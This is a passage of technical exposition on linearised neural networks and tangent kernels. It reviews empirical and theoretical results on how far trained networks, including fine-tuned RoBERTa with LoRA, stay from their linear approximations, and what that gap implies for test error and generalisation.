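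Conditioning also affects how well the linearised networks train. They had far more parameters than training examples, yet they reached training accuracies of only 55% and 61%. To find out why, Chizat and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the original VGG-11's tangent kernel on 500 images, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues because the network has ten outputs per image. The largest ten or so were about ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. The slowest pattern of errors therefore shrinks about 5,000 times more slowly than the fastest. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the problem seems to come from the network rather than the photographs.

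The accuracies in the table therefore come from linearised models that stopped training long before they fitted the data. Slow training explains part of their difference from the standard networks, and a linearised network with a better-conditioned kernel could do better. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, which is still below the standard networks in the table.

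### Linearising partway through training

A network can also be linearised partway through training instead of at its random starting point. The Taylor expansion is taken at the parameters the network has reached, and only the linear model is trained from there. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. ResNet20 has 16 to 64 channels per layer, which makes it much narrower than the networks above.

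Fort and colleagues found that linearising after three or four epochs (passes through the training data) instead of at initialisation reduced the linear model's test error by at least a factor of 3. When they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model did about as well as the network after its full 200 epochs. This comparison somewhat favours the linear models, because they stopped training each one at the time that gave the lowest test error.

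The tangent kernel followed the same course. Fort and colleagues measured the distance between the kernel matrices K and K' at two times as

1 − Tr(KK'ᵀ)/(‖K‖_F ‖K'‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. The kernel changed quickly in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

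The distance ignores changes in the kernel's overall size, so it can be zero even if every entry has doubled. This is reasonable for a linearised model trained to convergence under squared error. Doubling the kernel makes training twice as fast, but the factors of 2 cancel in k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹, so the final prediction depends on the residual in the same way. Lee and colleagues' measure, the relative change in the matrix, includes changes of size, so the two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable.

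Fort and colleagues tested whether large steps explain why the network leaves its linear approximation so quickly. They continued training the full network from each intermediate point at the lowest learning rate that still let it converge in 1,000 epochs. When they switched to this rate during the first few epochs, the full network still reached a lower error than the linear model from the same point, but the advantage disappeared when they switched later. Small steps are therefore not enough to keep a network of this width close to its linear approximation early in training. They may be enough later, though equal errors don't show that the predictions are the same.

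Linearising the network later in training should work better partly because the residual at the point of expansion is smaller by then, and the general bound for squared error grows with the square of that residual. The gradients at that point may also suit the task better. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Fort and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from the same intermediate parameters, changing only the random order of the mini-batches. Pairs that split in the first two or three epochs ended up in separate regions of low error, with higher error on the straight line between them, and disagreed on more test labels than pairs that split later. In ordinary training, some of the disagreement between a network and its linearised model may therefore be due to the random order of the mini-batches. The disagreement between two runs of the same network would be a useful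 baseline, but none of the comparisons above includes one, and Fort and colleagues report only errors for their linearised models.

More recent work on the gap itself has concentrated on cases the theory covers. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues measured the largest difference between the network and its linearised model over held-out validation inputs and found that it shrinks as the network widens. This matches their theorem for training with a penalty on the distance from θ₀.

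### Pretrained language models

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new task, usually with little data. Here θ₀ is the pretrained model's parameter vector. Most proofs for wide networks assume random initial weights, so they do not apply, but the general bound for well-conditioned problems still does. Fine-tuning also seems favourable to linearisation because the model may already do well on the new task, in which case the residual is small and the parameters don't need to move far.

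Wei, Hu and Steinhardt found in 2022 that kernel regression with the gradients of a pretrained image model came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning's accuracy on several image tasks. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to language in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They tested RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In most experiments, they added a prompt that turned the task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, the prompt might be "It was ___", and the model compares "great" and "terrible" for the blank.

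The following table shows the average test accuracy over five random training sets for seven of the tasks. Fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR (sentiment) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| AG News (news topic) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
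| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The two methods were almost equally accurate on the sentiment tasks. On SNLI with 64 examples per class, the fine-tuned model and the kernel predictor must disagree on at least 12% of the test examples on average, and on TREC they must disagree on at least 15%. The difference in accuracy grew with the amount of data on QNLI, MNLI and SNLI, but shrank on TREC. The output difference in Lee and colleagues' experiments also grew with the amount of data.

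Kernel regression finds its own solution instead of using the fine-tuned parameters, so the table gives evidence about the prediction gap, though only through accuracy. Malladi and colleagues also evaluated the Taylor expansion at the fine-tuned parameters, which tests the Taylor remainder, again only through accuracy. They counted the expansion as adequate if it achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. For example, if the pretrained model is right on 80% of examples and the fine-tuned model on 90%, an expansion that is right on 85% passes.

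Their third test compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. It allowed the entries to change by up to twice their size on average, so the kernel could pass even if a typical entry tripled. They chose the thresholds for their tests by hand and recommend looking at the underlying numbers. With these thresholds, 8 of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests, including the requirement that the kernel predictor reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The experiments did not measure parameter drift or a gradient Lipschitz constant, and the change in the kernel is only indirect evidence about how fast the gradients change.

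The kernel approximation consistently failed on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA, a task on the polarity of opinions. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts were the cause. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives little indication of the task. In MNLI and SNLI, joining two sentences with the word "Maybe" often produced ungrammatical text. MPQA examples are often one or two words long, so the sentiment prompt did not fit them. On other tasks, removing the prompt widened the kernel predictor's gap behind fine-tuning from 3 percentage points to as much as 16.

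The theory gives a reason why prompts could matter. It assumes that, with a suitable prompt, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, so its parameters need to move very little.

The results do not fit this explanation neatly. The pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, yet the kernel predictor did poorly there. On QNLI and RTE (which, like MNLI and SNLI, tests whether one sentence implies another), the pretrained model was close to chance, yet the kernel predictor came fairly close to fine-tuning. Starting well above chance therefore doesn't guarantee that linearisation works, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either.

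The learning rate and the optimiser matter for language models as well. On AG News, the kernel predictor did well, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not stay close to its linear approximation. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the large learning rate they chose when tuning for accuracy. A smaller rate might have solved the task without leaving the linear regime.

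Adam also changes which kernel is relevant. Early in training, it moves each parameter by roughly the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For a linearised model, the effect of a step on x' at the input x is then proportional to

∇f(x;θ₀) · sign(∇f(x';θ₀)),

which is not symmetric in x and x'. Malladi and colleagues tested this kernel and a symmetric version of it. The two gave similar results on most tasks, but on TREC the asymmetric kernel reached only 21–23%, against 58–82% for the symmetric one. They point out that their solver for the asymmetric problem may be partly to blame.

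### Drift and output differences in LoRA fine-tuning

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured both the parameter drift and the difference in outputs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed, adds a product BA of two much smaller matrices, and trains only B and A. They added a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the drift and varied its strength λ.

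| Penalty λ | CoLA: drift | CoLA: output difference | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: drift | SST-2: output difference | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

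(CoLA is a task about whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The accuracies are those of the fine-tuned model.)

The output difference is the Euclidean distance between the two models' outputs. Unlike the accuracies in the previous experiments, it compares individual predictions. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues define it on the training inputs, so it may not measure the gap on unseen examples. The table also gives no accuracy for the linearised model.

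A stronger penalty mostly reduced both the drift and the output difference, and up to λ = 10 it reduced accuracy only slightly. But drift alone did not predict the output difference in these experiments. On SST-2, removing the strongest penalty multiplied the drift by 8.6. If the Taylor remainder were the main source of error and the curvature stayed constant, the output difference would have grown by a factor of about 74, but it grew by a factor of only 1.6. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0, the drift rose almost fivefold while the output difference fell. The theory of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues includes gradient Lipschitz constants, but the table does not report them, so one can't tell how much of this mismatch comes from varying curvature.

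The differences are also sizable. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measure how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are using the KL divergence. Without a penalty it was 0.54 on SST-2, and the lowest value in the experiment was 0.106, on CoLA with λ = 50. If these are averages per example, 0.54 is as large as the divergence between a model that gives a class a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it about 0.4, and 0.106 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.71.

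Some of the difference may come from the paper's comparison setup. In the proof of its main bound, the penalty applies to the fine-tuned model but not to the linearised one, so the two can differ even if the model is exactly linear in its parameters. For example, take the model f = θ with θ₀ = 0, one target r, and the paper's squared-error loss (θ − r)². Without a penalty, training ends at θ = r. With the penalty, it ends at θ = 2r/(2 + λ), so for λ = 2 the outputs differ by r/2.

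The same problem appears in the bound itself:

‖f(X;θ_t) − f_lin(X;θ̄_t)‖ ≤ 2 Lip(f)² ‖r₀‖ (4L_n‖r₀‖/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^{−λt})/λ).

X is the set of training inputs, and Lip(f) bounds the norm of the Jacobian. For a linear model, L_n is zero, so the bound goes to zero as λ does. But for any positive λ the bound grows without limit over time, so it doesn't prove that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer. Plenk and colleagues, like Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, give both models the same penalty, which is why their bounds on the gap can go to zero as the network widens.

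LoRA adds a source of nonlinearity of its own. One of the two matrices, say B, starts at random values and the other, A, starts at zero, so that BA is zero at first. If training changes them by δB and δA, the weight matrix changes by

B·δA + δB·δA.

The linearised model keeps only the term B·δA, so it trains A and leaves B at its random starting values, whereas ordinary LoRA training changes both. Even a model that is linear in W has a nonzero prediction gap under LoRA once δB is no longer negligible. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with large enough B and A has nearly the same initial tangent kernel as full fine-tuning, but this result applies to the start of training and does not remove the term δB·δA.

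*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a check of the linear regime on LLaMA-3-8B, which has about 64 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base.

The LoRA tangent kernel is also poorly conditioned, so bounds that divide by a power of σ_min are of no use for it. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that its smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, even with only 32 training examples. After they added 0.0001 to every eigenvalue, the largest was still between 2,320 and 11,618 times the smallest on CoLA, depending on which matrices they trained.

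## What a small gap says about test error

A bound on the prediction gap compares two models with each other. To learn something about accuracy from it, one has to bring in the true values. Let y be the true value at a random test input x, and measure a model's test error by the root mean square (RMS) of y minus its prediction. Write a for the linearised model's error at x and b for the linearised prediction minus the network's, so the network's error is a + b. Let A and B be the RMS sizes of a and b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ab is at most AB, so

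E(a + b)² = E a² + 2E ab + E b² ≤ (A + B)².

Swapping the two models gives the reverse inequality. The RMS test errors of the network and its linearised model therefore differ by at most B, the RMS prediction gap. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state this bound and give it as their reason for studying linearised models in the rest of their lectures. The bound holds for any two models and any labels if all the averages use the same test distribution.

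If the linearised model has an RMS error of 0.30 and the gap is at most 0.05, the network's RMS error is between 0.25 and 0.35. The linearised model's mean squared error is 0.09, and the network's is between 0.0625 and 0.1225. The largest possible increase, 0.0325, is 13 times the squared gap. Nearly all of it comes from the term 2E[ab], where a is the linearised model's error and b is the difference between the two models' predictions. That term reaches its maximum only if b is proportional to a at every input. If a and b are uncorrelated, the network's RMS error is at most about 0.304.

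Label noise narrows the range. Suppose that y is f*(x) plus random noise that no model can predict, and that the noise accounts for 0.08 of the linearised model's mean squared test error of 0.09. The linearised model is then at an RMS distance of 0.10 from f*. By the rule, the network is between 0.05 and 0.15 from f*, so its RMS test error is between 0.287 and 0.320.

The gap has to be small compared with the test error, not just with the outputs. In the numerical example for the general bound, the bound is 3.6, so the network's error could be anything from 0 to 3.9. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on labels of ±1. The large bound doesn't show that the models differ, either, since tighter constants reduced it to about 0.048.

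For two-class cross-entropy, a change in the output changes the loss on an example by at most the same amount. The average test losses of the two models therefore differ by at most the average absolute gap, which never exceeds the RMS gap.

### When both models predict the same label

Suppose a classifier predicts class +1 or −1 according to the sign of its output. The network and the linearised model can disagree at x only if their outputs differ by at least the margin |f_lin(x;θ̄_t)|, which is the distance of the linearised output from zero. If the gap between the outputs is at most ε at every input, the predicted labels agree wherever the margin exceeds ε. For example, if 30 of 1,000 test inputs have margins of at most ε, the two error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. For squared error, the linearised model's closed-form solution gives the margins without test labels.

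A bound g on the RMS gap gives a weaker result. Choose any threshold s. Where the margin exceeds s, a disagreement requires a gap above s, and by Chebyshev's inequality this happens on at most a fraction g²/s² of inputs. The share of inputs on which the labels differ is therefore at most

(share of inputs with margin at most s) + g²/s².

With g = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the last term is 4%.

With several classes, each model predicts the class with the largest output. If each output differs by at most ε between the two models, they predict the same class on every input where the linearised model's largest output exceeds its second largest by more than 2ε.

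### Bad predictions carry over too

The bounds on the gap do not depend on whether the training labels follow a rule or come from coin flips. The labels enter Theorem 5.1 only through the length of the initial residual, which is √n in either case if the initial output is zero and the labels are ±1. A sufficiently wide network therefore stays close to its linearised model even when the labels are coin flips. Both models then fit the training labels perfectly and do no better than chance on new inputs.

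A small gap thus means that the network's test error is close to the linearised model's, whether that error is high or low. Showing that the network generalises requires a separate argument that the linearised model does. The next section covers tasks where the linearised model does poorly.

### The random initial output

One source of test error is the initial output f(x;θ₀), which the linearised model keeps as its starting point. Let y now be the vector of training targets and f_n(θ₀) the vector of initial training outputs. Rearranging the closed-form solution for squared error shows that, after full training, the linearised model predicts

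k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹y + u(x), where u(x) = f(x;θ₀) − k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹f_n(θ₀).

The first term is what kernel regression would predict from the targets alone. The second term, u(x), does not depend on the targets. It is zero at the training inputs, where training has completely corrected the initial output, but it is usually nonzero elsewhere. In the one-parameter model at x = 2, the two terms are 2.4 and −1, which add up to 1.4, as before.

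For a randomly initialised network, u contains no information about the task, and on average it adds error. A short argument, which is not in the papers, shows this for networks without an output bias. Flipping the signs of all the initial output weights flips the sign of the initial output but leaves the kernel K₀ unchanged. If both sets of weights are equally likely, u(x) is as likely to be positive as negative, and the squared error at x, averaged over the two sets, is the squared error of kernel regression plus u(x)². A pretrained model is different because its initial output already contains useful predictions.

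The size of this effect depends on the scale of the initial weights, as Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, showed for ReLU networks. Suppose that the network has q layers of weights and no initial biases, and multiply all its initial weights by κ. In the parameterisation they use, this multiplies the initial output and its gradients by κ^q. The factors cancel in k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹y, but u grows as κ^q. They prove that, for a wide enough network of width m, the RMS error on a fixed test set is with high probability

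- at most E_int + O(κ^q + 1/√m);
- at least Jκ^q − E_int − O(1/√m).

E_int is the error of kernel regression, and J is a positive number that does not depend on κ. Doubling κ multiplies u by 4 in a network with one hidden layer and by 8 in a network with two.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images of zeros and ones, using networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 units or two of 2,000. At small κ, the trained networks were about as accurate as kernel regression. At larger κ, the mean squared test error grew roughly as κ^{2q}, although every network had a training error below 0.00001. The networks also stayed close to their linearised models, so the experiment shows that test error can be poor even when the gap is small.

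Reducing κ, like reducing the scale factor α, means the network needs more width to stay close to its linear approximation. It also slows training. Nonnenmacher and colleagues recommend lowering κ step by step for as long as the validation error improves and training remains practical. Subtracting the initial output or using the paired initialisation removes u without these drawbacks, although pairing doubles the size of the network.

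### The effect of the optimiser

The linearised model's test error also depends on the optimiser used to train it. AdaGrad, for example, divides each parameter's step by the root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Suppose a linear model has two parameters and zero initial output, and its only training example has gradient (3, 1) and target 1. Gradient descent and AdaGrad both fit this example exactly, but their predictions differ at a test input with gradient (1, 3). Gradient descent predicts 6/10 = 0.6, while AdaGrad moves both parameters by the same amount and predicts 4/4 = 1.

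Nonnenmacher and colleagues prove that a wide network also stays close to its linearised model under an adaptive optimiser, if the optimiser's scaling of the steps is nearly constant. The network then has nearly the same test error as a linearised model trained with the same optimiser. In their experiments, AdaGrad and Adam gave higher test error than gradient descent at the same low training error. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with small steps ends at nearly the same predictions as full-batch gradient descent, so a result about the fit closest to θ₀ applies to both, but not to Adam.

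### Low-degree polynomials in two-layer networks

Some of the most precise results on test error are for two-layer networks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that linearising such a network gives a sum of two models. The first has features σ(w_j·x) and corresponds to changes in the output weights, and the second has features σ'(w_j·x)x and corresponds to changes in the input weights, where w_j are the random initial weights.

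Theorem 6.1 in the survey by Bartlett and colleagues covers training the output weights only. The network is linear in those weights, so the prediction gap is zero. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions, and each label is f*(x) plus independent noise. The theorem assumes that the number of examples n and the number of neurons m differ by at least a small power of d, and that the smaller of them lies well between d^k and d^{k+1} for some whole number k. As d grows, the trained model then learns only the part of f* that consists of polynomials of degree up to k. This matches a count of coefficients, since there are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k.

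For example, let d = 100 and n = 1,000, with a much wider network. Then n lies between d and d², so k = 1. If f* has a linear part of RMS size 0.8 and a quadratic part of size 0.6, the limiting RMS distance from f* is 0.6. A different network whose predictions stay within 0.05 of this model's would be between 0.55 and 0.65 from f*. (The theorem is a limit for large d, so at d = 100 these numbers are only a guide.)

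The noise does not appear in the limit, even if training uses no penalty and the model fits every noisy label exactly. The reason is that high-degree polynomials take nearly unrelated values at different random inputs. Their contribution to the kernel matrix is therefore roughly a multiple cI of the identity, while their contribution to k₀(x) at a new input is close to zero. If K_low and k_low(x) are the low-degree parts, the prediction is approximately

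k_low(x)ᵀ(K_low + cI)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for regression with a penalty c, although no penalty was added. The high-degree part lets the model fit the noise at the training inputs but has almost no effect at other inputs.

This protection fails when m is close to n. The feature matrix is then nearly square and has very small singular values, so fitting the noise takes large weights. Bartlett and colleagues report simulations with d = 100, n = 400 and a linear target, in which the test error peaked at m = n. Without a penalty, the error there would become infinite in the limit of large d.

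When training changes the input weights, the prediction gap is no longer zero. For random Gaussian inputs, fixed output weights of ±1 and a smooth activation, Theorem 5.4 of the survey bounds the RMS gap by a constant times

√(n²/(md)) + √(n⁵/(md⁴)),

when n is at least d but at most a fixed power of d. The gap is small if m is much larger than n⁵/d⁴, which is ten million for d = 100 and n = 1,000, before constants. The network then generalises about as well as the linearised model. Bartlett and colleagues report that several parts of the polynomial picture have been extended to this linearised model as well.

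### A margin condition for deep ReLU networks

For classification, one can assume that the initial gradients separate the classes. In 2025, Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, studied networks with q hidden layers, inputs of length 1 and zero initial output, trained by gradient descent on two-class cross-entropy. They assume that there is a direction v of length 1 in parameter space with

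y_i v·∇f(x_i;θ₀) ≥ γ for every training example, where γ > 0.

By moving a unit distance along v, the linearised model can thus classify every training example correctly with an output of size at least γ. If the width is at least of order q¹⁶d/γ⁸ and the number of steps times the step size is of order n, the test loss, averaged over the steps of training, is at most of order

q⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The dependence on n and γ is the best possible apart from logarithms. An earlier bound for deep ReLU networks was of order e^{O(q)}√(m/n)/γ, so it grew exponentially with depth and also grew with the width m.

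The proof starts from a parameter vector at distance 2 ln(T)/γ from θ₀ along v, where T is the number of steps. There the linearised outputs have the correct sign and a size of at least 2 ln T. Since the network is nearly linear in this region, its training loss there is at most 1/T. Gradient descent stays within a distance of order ln(T)/γ of this point. Networks so close to θ₀ have a limited ability to fit random labels, which limits the difference between their training and test losses.

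The proof uses the linearised model only to show that a good solution exists near θ₀. It doesn't involve training that model, so it needs no bound on how far the network's training path separates from the linearised model's. This helps with cross-entropy, where the gap between their predictions can grow without limit.

The margin assumption excludes labels that are unrelated to the inputs, as the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows. Averaging the condition over the examples shows that γ is at most the length of the average of y_i∇f(x_i;θ₀). For coin-flip labels, these vectors mostly cancel, and their average has length about G/√n, where G is the typical length of a gradient. So nγ² is at most about G², and the bound does not shrink as n grows.

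Li, Lei and colleagues also describe a bound from *Fine-Grained Analysis* in which the distance from θ₀ plays a similar role. For a two-layer network, the bound is of order √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), where K is the limiting kernel matrix. If the initial output is zero, yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared distance that the parameters of a linearised model with this kernel move to fit the labels. Suppose the kernel equals 1 on the diagonal and the labels are ±1. If the labels lie along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue n/2, the squared distance is 2 and the bound is of order √(2/n). If each label is chosen by a fair coin flip, the squared distance is at least n on average, and the bound is too large to be useful.

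To test their predicted rate, Li, Lei and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a noisy version of the XOR problem, in which only two of the d input coordinates determine the label. Here γ is of order 1/d, so the predicted rate is d²/n, and they measured a test error of about 0.15d²/n. The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The networks had width 128, while for d = 6 the theorem's width requirement includes a factor of 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. Also, only 64 inputs are possible at that d, so 64 independent draws would include about 63% of the inputs used for testing.

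### Which patterns the network learns first

The results so far concern the size of the test error. Bowman and Montúfar's bound for a limited training time also shows how different parts of the error shrink, if the initial output is zero and the labels contain no noise. They split the test residual f(x;θ_t) − f*(x) into eigenfunctions of the limiting kernel, which are patterns of error across the whole input distribution. With infinite width and infinite data, the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^{−λt}, as the components of the linearised model's training error do. At time 5, a component with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its initial size, and one with λ = 0.01 to 95%.

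The bound implies that finite networks trained on finite datasets approximately keep this order on test inputs. Earlier results of this kind for deep networks covered only the training set. The order depends on the architecture and the input distribution, not on the target function. For a fixed stopping time, the width only needs to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

If λ is the k-th largest eigenvalue, a training time of order 1/λ is enough to learn the target's top k components to a mean squared error of ε. The proof requires a width of order λ⁻⁸/ε² and a training set of order λ⁻⁶/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, these are 10¹⁰ and 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The remaining test error is at most about the size of the target's other components, which can be large.

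Bowman and Montúfar say that they did not aim for a guarantee of low test error, but they sketch one for targets that the limiting kernel can represent. Let c_i be the target's component along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ_i, and suppose that N² = Σ c_i²/λ_i is finite. Since λe^{−2λt} is never larger than 1/(2et), the mean squared error of the ideal kernel method at time t is

Σ c_i² e^{−2λ_i t} ≤ N²/(2et) ≈ 0.18N²/t.

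Stopping training at a time of order 1/ε therefore reduces the error to order ε, if the network and dataset are large enough to follow the ideal method until then. The argument does not cover later training, when the kernel can adapt to the target.

### Golikov's bound for nearly linear networks

The same reasoning can be applied to other simple models. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (Golikov, 2024) compares a network with one whose output is linear in the input x rather than in the parameters. The networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 1 − ε, so the network is linear in x at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1.

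Golikov trains a linear network in the same way and uses its weights to build a substitute for the original network. Under squared error, with inputs rescaled to have uncorrelated coordinates, this substitute depends on only 2d numbers learned from the data. If the computer stores each number with p bits, there are at most 2^{2pd} possible substitutes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's test error rate is then at most

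R̂_γ + √((2pd ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) + C(t)ε²/γ.

Here R̂_γ is the share of training examples that the network does not classify correctly with an output of size at least γ. The square root bounds the difference between the substitute's training and test errors. The last term accounts for the difference between the substitute and the network, and C(t) grows without limit during training. One can calculate the last two terms before training.

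The bound is informative only in very restricted cases. Golikov tested it on the 60,000 MNIST training images, with the task of separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9. With p = 32, the square-root term alone is about 0.13 for images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and about 0.54 for the full 28 × 28 pixels, which is already above the error rate of guessing. Even on the 7 × 7 images, the whole bound was below that rate only for partly trained networks with a slope of at least 0.99. With p = 16, a slope of 0.999 and a specially chosen initialisation, the bound was informative for 14 × 14 images but slightly worse than guessing for full-sized images.

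To see how much could be gained from better proofs, Golikov also measured the terms directly, using test images. The estimate was informative for slopes down to 0.6, but only until the network began to fit the data better than any linear model could. Golikov notes that if the network and its substitute both fit the training data, the comparison can show that the network is not much worse than the substitute, but never that it is better. Likewise, a bound on the prediction gap allows the network to have a lower test error than its linearised model but cannot prove that it does.

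## Tasks on which the linearised model generalises worse

On some tasks, a network has a much lower test error than its linearised model. Chizat and colleagues built a task that let them control how close the two models stay. A fixed two-layer ReLU network with three neurons, the "teacher", generates the targets. A "student" with 50 neurons learns them by gradient descent on squared error, from 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. The student's initial weights have standard deviation τ, and the paired initialisation makes its initial output zero. τ² acts as the scale factor, so a large τ keeps the student in the linear regime.

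Over ten runs, the average test loss was low for small τ, rose as τ grew, and levelled off at exactly the linearised model's test loss. Chizat and colleagues also plotted the lowest test loss each student reached during training, to check that the poor results were not just due to training for too long.

A further experiment varied the student network's width m, multiplying its output by either 1/√m or 1/m. With 1/√m, wide students entered the linear regime and generalised poorly. With 1/m, the test loss stayed fairly close to zero at large widths. Whether extra neurons hurt generalisation therefore depends on how the output is scaled.

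### Fixed and learned features

The linearised student can only combine the fixed features σ(w·x) and σ'(w·x)x from the previous section, where σ is now ReLU and w is a neuron's random initial weight vector. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given teacher direction is typically about 0.1, so the linearised student can approximate each teacher neuron only by summing many features whose weight vectors point in very different directions from that neuron's.

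If a network's neurons move during training, they can turn towards the teacher's directions. To turn through a large angle, a weight vector has to move a distance comparable to its own length, which is proportional to τ. When τ is small, the neurons can turn a long way before the student fits the data, whereas when τ is large, small relative changes are enough to fit the data and the neurons stay close to their initial directions. Chizat and colleagues showed this in two dimensions with 20 neurons and 15 training points. Training loss was near zero for both small and large τ, but the neurons lined up with the teacher's only when τ was small.

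The linearised student has at most 2,500 independent features (this count is not in the paper). Pairing leaves 25 distinct initial neurons, and each contributes at most 100 independent features, because for ReLU the feature ReLU(w·x) is a combination of that neuron's 100 other features. There are 5,050 independent quadratic terms in 100 variables, so the linearised student cannot represent most quadratic functions, however much data it has. This is consistent with another experiment, in which Chizat and colleagues trained the student on a continuing supply of fresh examples and it still ended at a clearly higher loss at large τ than at small τ.

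*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) covers networks that decide whether two inputs are the same or different. When the hidden weights can change substantially, the weights for the two inputs become parallel or opposite, and the network reaches the best possible accuracy after training on enough different symbols. In the linear regime, this structure does not form, so the network needs much more data and its performance depends strongly on the input dimension. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned an XOR task with one region of the inputs missing from the training set. Only the networks with small initial weights, which learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, classified the missing region correctly.

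### Which polynomials a linearised network can fit

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved limits on how complicated a function linearised two-layer networks can learn, for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. The results hold as d grows, for any whole number ℓ, if the width or sample size stays away from the ends of its range by a small power of d.

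| What trains | What limits the model | Highest degree it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | Width between d^ℓ and d^{ℓ+1}, unlimited data | ℓ |
| Input weights only | Width between d^ℓ and d^{ℓ+1}, unlimited data | ℓ + 1 |
| Either, at infinite width | Between d^ℓ and d^{ℓ+1} training examples | ℓ |

Any part of the target above this degree remains as error. Counting coefficients gives the same limits, as in the previous section. Training the input weights gives each neuron d parameters instead of one, which raises the limit by one degree.

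The limit on sample size holds for every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. This includes the infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth with normally distributed initial weights. Such a kernel is equally sensitive to all input directions, so it cannot emphasise the few that matter for a particular target function.

Suppose the target is a single ReLU neuron, ReLU(w·x), where w has length 1 and d = 100. Since w·x is approximately standard normal, the variance of the target is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The linear part accounts for 0.250, the quadratic part for 0.080, and higher degrees for the remaining 0.011. With 1,000 examples, which is between d and d², the kernel predictor learns only the linear part and has a mean squared error of about 0.091.

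A network with one trainable neuron has only 100 unknown weights. For activations that meet certain technical conditions, Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent reaches an error of order (d log d)/n once n is at least of order d log d. The table compares this network with the linearised model, ignoring the constant in this rate.

| Training examples | Kernel predictor's error | (d log d)/n |
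|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 10,000,000 | at least 0.011 | 0.00005 |

At 1,000 examples, the rate for the trained neuron is worse than the error of always predicting the mean, so it shows an advantage only with more data. The kernel does much worse on some targets than in this example. On x₁³ − 3x₁, it cannot beat a constant prediction until n is close to d³, which is a million examples for d = 100.

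Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations in 30 and 50 dimensions. The model with trainable input weights learned a quadratic target but did no better than a constant prediction on a cubic one. A two-layer network with its input weights along the coordinate axes had a much lower error on the cubic target. They chose those axes knowing the target, so the result shows that a good network exists, but not that training would find it.

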